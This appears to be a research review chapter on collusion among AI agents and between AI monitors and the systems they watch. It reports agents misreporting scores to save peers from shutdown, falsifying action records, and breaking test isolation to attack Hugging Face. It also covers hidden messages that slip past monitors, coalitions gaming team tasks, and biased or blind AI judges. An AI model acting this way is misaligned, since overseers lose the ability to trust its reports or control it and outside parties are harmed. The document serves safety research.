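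Larger models can sometimes exchange hidden messages without agreeing on a method beforehand. Researchers in the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages in pictures and let it choose the method. According to Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026), a separate copy of Fable that knew nothing about the method recovered 39 messages, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. Fable recovered 42 of 50 messages from pictures Astra had made. Heute's *KI versteckt geheime Botschaften in Bildern* adds that neither model invented an entirely new type of code.

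If a model from another company can read a message without knowing the code, a monitor that runs on a similar model can read it too, provided that it looks for hidden messages. The steganographic gap between the intended receiver and a capable outsider would then be small, which makes these results less alarming than they may look. However, a person glancing at the pictures would probably notice nothing, and a monitor that checks only text would miss the message.

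In an Oxford test described in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), agents played blackjack while one of them counted cards and used a code the monitors lacked to tell another how to bet. Monitors that read the public conversation could not tell these sessions from honest ones unless they had seen examples of the kind of code involved. Given examples of collusion from a different task, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. Detectors that read the models' internal activity separated colluding sessions from honest ones almost perfectly.

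Clubic's *Ces IA ont inventé un code secret pour tricher au blackjack* explains that the researchers told the agents to cooperate in secret and gave them a private channel to agree on a new code before each session. The experiment therefore shows what a monitor can miss once agents have a motive and a shared code, but doesn't show that agents would develop either on their own.

### Hidden messages that nobody requested

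Language agents can learn to hide messages during training even when no one asks them to. Mathew and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, and Rose and colleagues summarize the result as simple steganography that emerged from badly specified training incentives. Some experiments trained the models themselves, while others used separate models to study labeled results and rewrite the agents' instructions. Both methods gave the agents many chances to find out what worked.

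*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment that involved only one model at a time. The researchers trained a small model to track a coin through a series of flips while writing out its reasoning. They rewarded correct answers and penalized the words the reasoning would normally need. In successful runs, the model replaced those words with arbitrary symbols and kept solving the task.

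To check that the symbols carried information, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a fixed symbol that was often wrong. Accuracy fell from 98 percent to about 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Starting the reasoning without a symbol left accuracy at 98 percent. In another task, the model also learned to disguise names that the researchers had never penalized.

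This is good evidence that penalizing what a model writes can teach it to write the same thing differently. It is weaker evidence about collusion, because the sender and receiver were the same model and so easily agreed on a convention. The filter also checked only for forbidden strings, and a person reading the text could probably have worked out the substitution.

Dineen and colleagues came closer to the case of two separate agents, using current models without further training. In their main task, a security company's agent knows which of four network connections is malicious but has instructions to keep this confidential. It writes a summary of a public report on the incident. A customer's agent reads the summary and blocks one of the connections. If it blocks the malicious one, the pair scores a point. A monitor compares every summary with the report and rejects any that seems to disclose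 the secret or go beyond the report.

Each game lasted 60 rounds. The receiver learned only whether its choice had scored, not what the right answer was. GPT-5.6 Sol was the receiver and monitor in every game, and each of five models was the sender in ten games. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Sender | Correct choices after 60 rounds | Summaries delivered |
|---|---|---|
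| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Sol and Terra leaked the secret reliably, Opus leaked it in three of its ten games, and the receiver could only guess from Luna's summaries. Sonnet scored below chance because the monitor rejected most of its final summaries and the researchers counted each rejection as a wrong choice.

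When Sol was the sender, the same summaries were almost useless to a receiver without memory of the earlier rounds, which chose correctly 26.2 percent of the time. By the measure Anwar and colleagues suggest, the gap is roughly 70 percentage points. The monitor was in the same position as the receiver without memory, since it judged each summary without having seen the previous ones.

The sender may not have to intend to pass a hidden message. In a simpler version of the experiment, the sender chose among four ready-made summaries of the same facts. When the researchers erased the sender's memory after every round, the receiver still did better than chance, because the sender kept using one sentence for one of the secret values. When they erased the receiver's memory instead, accuracy fell almost to chance. A receiver can apparently learn a sender's habits.

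Not every model could communicate through hidden messages. Sol recovered the secret from Sonnet's choices at a rate well above chance, but when the two swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess on every final check.

Nobody asked these agents to create a code, and the sender was told to keep the secret. But the task gave them an unusually strong incentive to leak it, because leaking was the only way to score above chance. Agents that can succeed legitimately, such as a pricing agent that can earn a profit honestly, may never develop a hidden channel. The experiment shows that a strong enough reward can lead some models to disregard an instruction to keep a secret, but it doesn't measure how often agents hide messages in ordinary work.

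Collusion that agents never discuss openly is also poor evidence of hidden messages. Rose and colleagues examined a test environment in which agents colluded without being told to, and found that the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. In the other 227, the agents may have hidden messages in their text, but they may equally have reacted to one another's actions, as pricing programs do.

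### Rewriting messages

If a hidden message depends on the exact wording, changing the wording should destroy it. In the standard defense, a separate model paraphrases every message and passes on only the paraphrase. This works even against codes that nobody has discovered.

In the ten games in which Sol was the sender, Dineen and colleagues had another copy of Sol rewrite the final summaries, and the receiver's accuracy dropped from 98.8 to 45 percent. If the wrong choices were spread evenly across the three harmless connections, the information in each summary fell proportionally further, from about 1.9 bits to 0.14. At that rate, the eight bidders would need at least 22 messages to pass on three bits.

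Rewriting was a much weaker defense when the agents could adapt to it. In three new games, the researchers rewrote the summaries from the first round on, so the receiver learned from the rewritten versions. The pairs learned more slowly, but after 60 rounds their accuracy was 75 percent in one game and 87.5 percent in the other two, compared with 100 percent in matching games without rewriting. That is between 0.8 and 1.3 bits per summary, enough to send three bits in three or four summaries. Three games are too few to give a reliable figure, but they suggest that testing rewriting on a code the agents have already learned overstates how well it protects a system in daily use. Mathew and colleagues had also found that hidden messages can survive rewriting when the agents learn with it in place.

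Rewriting also damages legitimate messages. In one case, the rewriter changed a statement that logs were available into one that someone was actively reviewing them, which could mislead a customer during an attack. The researchers judged that in only 28 of the 160 final summaries did the original keep to the report and the rewrite preserve the original's facts. The receiver chose correctly on all 28 of these originals but on only 12 of their rewrites, so garbled facts don't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Every rewrite also takes time and computing power, which adds up when agents exchange thousands of messages.

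Even a rewriter that never makes a mistake can't block every hidden message, because it has to preserve what a message means, and the sender can hide information in its choice of what to write about. Motwani and colleagues proved that the capacity left after ideal rewriting can equal but not exceed the entropy of that choice. A sender that can freely choose among eight equally suitable things to report could therefore pass on up to three bits.

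Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, confirmed that information carried above the level of wording survives ordinary rewriting better than information carried in the wording itself. A rewriter that knew the agents' strategy removed much of this information. However, the main advantage of rewriting as a defence is that it can work without knowledge of how the agents communicate, and this version requires someone to discover or guess that first.

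A rewriter could also change the content by reordering points or leaving some out, but this requires knowing the task well enough to tell which choices matter. Motwani and colleagues give the example of an agent whose order of work depends on events the monitor can't see. If the agent mentions one job before another, the monitor can't tell whether the order reflects those events or is a signal, and changing it could disrupt the work.

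## Groups of agents that work against their task

Language agents do not need to hide their messages when nobody reads the channel they use. Agents that share a task have good reasons to talk in private, such as dividing up the work, and unlike rival sellers they start with a common goal. Some of them can still form a group that pursues its own aim. This can also happen among agents whose developer wants them to work separately.

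### A coalition inside a team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures what such a group, or coalition, gains. It treats a team's task as a distributed constraint optimization problem, in which each agent controls some of the choices and the result depends on how all the choices fit together. In one of its three tasks, the agents act as software engineers, and each picks one ticket, a small piece of work, from a shared list. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours, which determine how hard a ticket would be for it. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tickets taken, and falls with their difficulty for the agents who take them and whenever two agents take the same ticket. In the other tasks, agents schedule meetings or route patients and supplies between hospital departments. The agents talk for several rounds before making their choices.

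Let F(x) be the team's score for a complete set of choices x, and let G(x) be what the coalition wants instead. Nakamura and colleagues describe a partly loyal member as if it maximized

(1 − λ) × F(x) + λ × G(x).

An agent with a λ of 0 is fully loyal to the team, and one with a λ of 1 ignores the team's score. The formula only gives an auditor a way to describe how far the agents' behavior has shifted, and the agents don't calculate it themselves.

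A low team score does not reveal who gained from it. The researchers therefore calculate each agent's regret, which here is how much more the agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Then

coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it.

Suppose agents A and B form a coalition in a team with C and D. A earns 9 points, and no other choice would have earned it more. B earns 7 but could have earned 8. C earns 4 because it followed A's advice to skip an open ticket worth 8, and D earns 5 but could have earned 7. Average regret is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 inside the coalition and (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 outside it, so the coalition advantage is 3 - 0.5 = 2.5.

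The coalition advantage can miss a simple kind of gain. If A and B took the two best tickets first, C and D might then do as well as they could by choosing from the rest, because taking an occupied ticket brings a penalty. Everyone's regret would be zero, and so would the coalition advantage, even though A and B got the best work. The advantage can also be positive by chance if C and D choose badly, so single runs mean little without a comparison.

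### Nineteen models with a private channel

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one, without hinting that they should collude. In a second version, they also told the pair to maximize its joint reward. They compared both versions with runs that had only the public channel. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and its ratings agreed with human readers' ratings about as well as the readers agreed with each other.

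| Change from runs without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose conversation score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven of 19 is only slightly more than the nine or ten expected by chance. The private channel raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 across all the models (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there may have been no effect. The conversation score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71), which is hard to attribute to chance.

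But half a point is a small change on a scale where 1 stands for very weak hints of collusion and 2 for mild coordination that could be normal. In one private message the paper gives as an example, an agent claims a ticket that suits it and suggests that the two "avoid duplicates and cover more ground," which a helpful colleague could also write. The pair also had more opportunity to talk than the other agents did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation.

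The best evidence that the private channel affected the agents' actions comes from a follow-up with GPT-4.1-mini. Over 50 pairs of runs, the channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had stood out in the main experiment, and they present the result as exploratory.

Models whose conversations looked more collusive did not reliably gain more, and the correlation across models was slightly negative. Some coalitions colluded only "on paper." For instance, agents running on Kimi K2 gained little from their plans even when they chose before everyone else and better tickets were available. In other cases, coalition advantage rose while the conversations looked innocent. The judge may have missed something, or the pair may have been lucky. The Kimi coalition earned less when explicitly encouraged to deceive the others than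 when simply told to maximize joint reward.

A coalition's power depended heavily on what its members controlled. In the hospital task, one agent distributes supplies to all the hospitals. Coalitions that included this agent and sought their own reward usually came out ahead of their teammates. The team's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as in honest teams, so an owner who checked only the team's total result would not have noticed the collusion. When such coalitions tried to damage the result instead, the team's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of ordinary department agents generally achieved less.

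In the meeting task, when a coalition of agents falsely claimed that one participant was away all week, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. The lie harmed the schedule less than this rise in belief would suggest. The schedule was worse when each agent lied about a different participant, even though fewer agents believed these lies.

These teams were small, and the researchers chose the coalition's members. In July 2026, a much larger group formed during a test in which the agents received no such instruction.

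### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages through software they all had access to, and many of these then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

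The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the records. They found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

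Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had received an impossible task. In an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's tasks, the specified flaw does not allow a break-in. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The campaign that followed was largely an attempt to get around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers.

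Parts of the campaign were well organized. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. METR also found that about 7 percent of the agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

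On July 11, after one agent had found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others dropped their work and joined in. Many knew that this was outside their task. A few held back on ethical grounds, and three to six considered alerting a human, but none did. Early the next day, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

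### What remains disputed

Accounts differ on what the agents wanted. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. It analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, since most agents had both motives and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

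It is also unclear whether OpenAI's normal safeguards would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards." METR says OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity, for the test. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds that OpenAI had disabled monitoring systems and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests.

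OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thinks the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not investigate this. Detection would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which might not have happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

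It is also unclear how much the agents gained by working together. METR believes they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. By July 13, however, they had not found the general way to fool the scorer that they were looking for. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. He suggests cooperation helps more in a real attack, where speed matters and one agent can build on another's discovery.

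The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR's investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They found no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. METR's counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than its descriptions of motives.

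### Coordination across separate runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4, 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to compromise real software during the institute's cybersecurity tests by pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project. Anderson reports that instances of the model also coordinated with agents in other evaluation runs through public code repositories, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

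Testers usually treat separate runs as independent samples. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, they may infer that it succeeds about 30 percent of the time on its own. That inference fails if one run leaves behind an account or code that makes the next run easier. Anderson considers the case less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it matters because it involved a different company's model and a different tester.

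### Why so many agents joined

Some agents probably joined because others had. One acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent once one agent had confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. This rise could reflect imitation, but the discovery also made the attack more promising for every agent, whatever its peers did. Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a typical agent responds to its peers.

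According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training played an important part. Its models had learned to work as subagents, which carry out tasks for an orchestrator, an agent that directs others. This could explain why agents accepted orders from a stranger on a message board. One agent that hesitated to give up its own task reasoned, "We should obey collective." However, METR recorded an assignment or a division of labor as a reason for only 25 of the 100 agents that joined, and it did not investigate how OpenAI had trained the models. Mythos 5 would be a useful comparison if Anthropic trained it differently, but Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training.

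The agents may also have behaved alike because they were nearly identical and faced the same situation. The history of the message boards supports this. On July 6, OpenAI wiped an earlier board without noticing it. Two days later, new agents set up two more boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. Agents with the same model, tools and kind of task evidently tended to come up with the same idea. They may have picked up the habit in training, though, where OpenAI's agents had been using such boards since May.

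A common trigger explains why agents repeatedly invented message boards better than imitation does, because those agents had nobody to imitate. A common trigger does not explain how hundreds of agents divided up one attack, because they needed messages to do that. Training in obedience would best explain why some agents sacrificed their own tasks, but the evidence for this explanation is mostly OpenAI's opinion. Someone could test it by putting models that differ only in whether they had subagent training in the same situation. METR could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

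### Whether this was collusion

The attack on Hugging Face did the kind of harm that collusion requires, because it hurt an outside company. The message board also defeated the purpose of a test meant to measure each agent's ability. Even the agents that used the board to look for legitimate solutions were like students sharing answers during an exam. The collusion was explicit because the agents reached agreements by communicating.

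Collusion must also benefit the agents or their principals, and that benefit is harder to find here. The agents' principal, OpenAI, gained nothing. Many agents stopped running before they could submit an answer, and METR doesn't know whether they would have passed. It may be more accurate to say that the agents attempted to collude and did real damage in the process.

Some of the agents gave up their own chance of success for the group. METR noticed none that relied on the others' work without contributing, and very few that traded favors. Their behavior was closer to the collusion among agents with a shared goal that Hammond and colleagues described than to a cartel held together by fear of retaliation.

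The other cases fit the definition less well. In Colosseum, the private channel alone did not reliably give the pair an advantage, so on average those agents did not collude. Pairs often favored themselves when instructed to, but that instruction came from the researchers. The Mythos 5 agents undermined the independence of the test runs, but an agent can use an account that another agent has left behind without any agreement between them, and perhaps without knowing the other agent's aims.

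### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, and Anderson argues that the results often do not carry over to groups. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that are individually corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown, can be incorrigible as a group. For example, suppose two agents keep a service running, and each has the job of restarting the other if it stops. Neither resists its own shutdown, but an operator cannot stop both by shutting them down one at a time.

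Anderson also reports that Shen and colleagues found that organizations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than single agents running on the same model. Division of labor may be one reason, since an agent that sees only a small part of a project can't easily judge the whole. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group exploited this by splitting an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. People had planned the campaign, so the agents weren't colluding, but the case shows that a group can do harm that its members would refuse to do if they saw all of it.

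Rare behavior also matters more in large groups. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a dangerous step, such as using a stolen password. In a test of 100 runs, the step would most likely never occur. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 percent. If the agents share a message board, the others can then use the result. In the July incident, a single agent found the working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone.

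This calculation assumes that the agents act independently. If they are copies that react to the same trigger, it may be less likely that any of them takes the dangerous step, but if one does, hundreds may take it together. Anderson thinks developers underestimate this risk because they look mainly for agents that pursue a bad goal in every situation. The agents in July may have had no such goal, but many of them wanted to pass a test they could not pass honestly.

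Refusals protect a group only if enough members refuse. One agent recognized the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out, but the attack continued. Agents can also restrain one another. When one agent asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

Anderson expects such groups to become more ambitious over time, because agents with big goals need more help and so have more reason to recruit others, and because the groups that survive attempts to shut them down will tend to be persistent. He concedes that the evidence from July is mixed. The group had about 1,200 members and access to another company's systems, but it still seems to have wanted little more than a passing score.

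## Collusion between AI monitors and the systems they watch

Large groups of agents write far more than people can read, so developers increasingly use AI to monitor them. A monitor is useful only if it reports what it finds.

### The price of an honest report

Economists first studied this problem in human organizations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a principal, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who watches the agent. The agent knows something the principal doesn't, such as how easy the job is, and earns more while this stays secret. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of the secret and can hide this evidence but can't forge any. The agent can offer the supervisor a side payment to hide it.

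Suppose that the agent gains 100 at the principal's expense if the monitor keeps silent, and that any side payment loses 40 percent of its value on the way, perhaps because the two have to disguise it. The agent will pay up to 100, of which the monitor receives 60. The principal therefore has to pay the monitor more than 60 for a truthful report. In general,

reward for a report > (1 − share lost in the payment) × agent's gain from silence.

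The principal recovers 100 from each report but pays out more than 60, so the possibility of a bribe is expensive even if nobody ever pays one. The cost falls if the agent has less to gain or if side payments are harder to make. If the agent can gain only 50, a reward just above 30 is enough. If side payments lose 90 percent of their value, the reward in the original case falls to just above 10. Tirole concluded that coalitions can considerably reduce both supervision and communication within an organization.

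The percentage loss comes from a later version of the theory, Tirole's 1992 model, which takes the loss on side payments as given. In the 1986 model, according to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004), the supervisor dislikes risk, so the principal must balance preventing collusion against the supervisor's wish for steady pay.

An agent can also pay the monitor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model. Suppose the monitor has a 30 percent chance of finding evidence and looking costs it 3. The agent will pay up to 30 in advance, of which the monitor receives 18. Looking earns the monitor 0.3 times the reward, minus 3, so the reward now has to exceed 70 for the monitor to prefer looking. The extra 10 offsets the cost of looking, and it nearly disappears if looking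 costs little and usually finds evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel likewise found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when the supervisor is likely to get information at low cost.

Tirole assumes that the supervisor can't forge evidence. This assumption is important for AI monitors because a monitor that earns 60 for every alarm has a reason to raise false ones. The reward therefore works only if someone can check the monitor's report.

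### What an AI system could offer

AI systems usually have no money, and a monitor's reward is usually a score that it receives in training. But one system can repay another by being lenient in return. Suppose that two systems take turns watching each other, and that each can gain 100 by breaking a rule whenever its partner stays silent. A single report ends the arrangement, and both then follow the rules. If w, the weight on the next round, is 0.95, silence is worth

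100 × (0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + …) = 974

to the system whose turn it is to watch. A reward of 60 would not come close to breaking up this arrangement. However, a monitor that remembers nothing between cases, and whose training scored it on one case at a time, has no reason to expect anything in return. It might still be lenient if it reasons that a copy of itself in the other role would do the same, as in the superrational argument described earlier.

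If the monitor and the agent share a goal, neither has to pay the other to collude. Suppose the agent gains 100 if the monitor doesn't report it. A monitor that values that gain as much as the agent does loses 100 by reporting, so a reward of 99 for reporting is too small. If the monitor values that gain half as much, the reward has to exceed 50.

An agent may also deceive a monitor into passing its work, which is not collusion.

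### Three reasons for silence

In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the monitor ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and passed a larger share of the final summaries by Sol and its sister models than of those by the Claude models. The pass rates alone don't show why. The Claude summaries may have broken the rules more often, or Sol may have been more lenient toward text that resembled its own, or missed faults of a kind that it makes itself.

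A monitor that is too lenient could be colluding with the agent, favoring a certain kind of output or making the same mistakes as the agent:

| Cause | Does the monitor notice the fault? | Which faults does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate collusion | Yes | Those of agents that it wants to help or expects something from |
| Favoritism | It would in other work | Those in its own output or output like it |
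| Shared blind spot | No | Those it would have made itself, whoever made them |

Tirole's remedy applies to deliberate collusion. No reward can get a monitor to report a fault it doesn't see.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. In a test of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. On another set of questions, usually with ten options each, 349 models were tested and the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

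Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many models will choose a tempting wrong option, and when the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be marked as making the same error. Still, shared errors could make a monitor much less effective. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and its monitor gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 2, so the monitor would approve about 2 wrong answers. If both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of them, the monitor will approve 9.

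Buying the monitor from another company helps only a little. In the set with 71 models, pairs from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs with similar accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, with two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreeing on their errors an estimated 13 or so points more often than two average models.

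Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company as a judge by treating its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, in some cases especially those from their own company. This happened because a wrong answer counted as correct when the judge had made the same mistake. It could not have been favoritism, since the judges never saw the other models' work.

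Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had judges read actual answers. They measured how alike two models are by

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, two models that agree on 70 percent of questions when chance would give 60 percent have a similarity of 0.25. The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

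Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since an accurate judge resembles other accurate models, which deserve higher marks. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

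Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. But the judges relied on their own knowledge, so they would have passed any wrong answer they believed to be right. The experiment is therefore better evidence of shared blind spots than of favoritism. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. All these models are now old, and the questions had fixed answers, so the results may not carry over to a monitor that reviews an agent's actions.

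### Judges that favor their own work

To find favoritism, researchers need cases where the judge's verdict is demonstrably wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. They measured how often each of 12 judges passed outputs that had failed a requirement, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A judge that passes 15 percent of its own failures and 10 percent of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

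For simple writing instructions, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. For computer programs, the ratio ranged from 0.83 to about 20. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, even though 97 percent of its verdicts were correct. On medical conversations, where Pombal and colleagues had to use a vote among five models as their standard, five judges had ratios below 1, meaning they were stricter with themselves than with others.

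GPT-5's ratio of 20 may be weak evidence of favoritism. A capable model's faulty programs tend to contain subtle errors that it didn't see when it wrote them, while it may easily spot a weaker model's errors. Even a fair judge would then miss its own errors more often than the weaker model's.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for part of this problem in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still preferred its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally bad answer to the same question. If the judge prefers the substitute just as often, favoring itself can't be the reason it preferred its own answer.

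They applied this check to four earlier studies, with 16 models and 9 datasets. By their account, uncertainty about hard questions explained an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. The paper's abstract describes this figure differently, but the results for individual models fit this reading. One small Llama model chose its own worse answer 39 percent of the time, but only 7 percentage points more often than it chose the substitute. In 44 percent of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or a slight preference for others.

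The remaining bias may be a bigger concern in capable models. On one set of open-ended requests, it was about zero for the three smallest Qwen models, then rose with size to 12 points for the largest one listed. Some of it could still come from blind spots, since the judge made the error in its own answer but may never have made the one in the substitute.

Judges also seem to favor their own answers without knowing which ones they wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even though the names were hidden. Revealing the names shrank the effect by about 8 percent. Deliberate favoritism toward their own model should have made it grow, so the judges probably prefer the kind of answer they would write.

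### Models that protect other models

Showing that leniency is deliberate takes different evidence, because the monitor has to know about the fault and hide it. The closest evidence comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models from six developers. In one scenario, a model scores 20 answers by another agent against a benchmark. The agent will be shut down if it scores too low, and the researchers chose answers that would score too low if graded honestly. The model also learns how well the two worked together in the past, summed up as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

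Dawn Song, who led the research, stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that nobody told the models to protect the other agent. All eight models still did so in at least some runs, by misreporting results or otherwise interfering with its shutdown. They protected even agents with a record of being uncooperative, though less often than agents with a good record. The highest rate of protection in any test was 99 percent.

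*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models and at least 50 runs per condition, found effects in the same direction as the original study in most scenarios, but the effect sizes matched less consistently. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. The four models in this test protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI, so solidarity among AI systems probably does not explain the behavior. It was more consistent with giving an undeservedly good review to spare the subject a severe consequence.

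A shared blind spot is also unlikely, at least for Kimi K2.5. The replication used another model to classify Kimi's written reasoning and found that in 99 percent of the runs in which Kimi misbehaved, the reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. In some runs, Claude dealt with the conflict openly by refusing the task, which at least lets the principal know that something is wrong.

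This leniency was deliberate, but the protected agent didn't offer or ask for anything and may not have known about the review. The principal is still no better off than if the two had colluded. The leniency fits the case in which the monitor cares about what happens to the agent, so a large enough reward might still get the monitor to report honestly.

It is less clear how much of the behavior came from the setup. According to Google DeepMind research reported by Fortune, earlier findings of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from the wording of the prompts. Potter and colleagues did not tell the model to protect the other one, but a file describing a trusted colleague about to be shut down still draws attention to the relationship. A monitor in ordinary use would rarely see such a file.

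Another agent's presence can also change how a model judges itself. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models that had to evaluate themselves and faced shutdown. When the context included a peer, GPT-4o's rate of acting to preserve itself rose from 1 to 43 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2 to 83 percent. Not all the models resisted, and Yang describes one pattern as full compliance.

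### Would many different systems collude?

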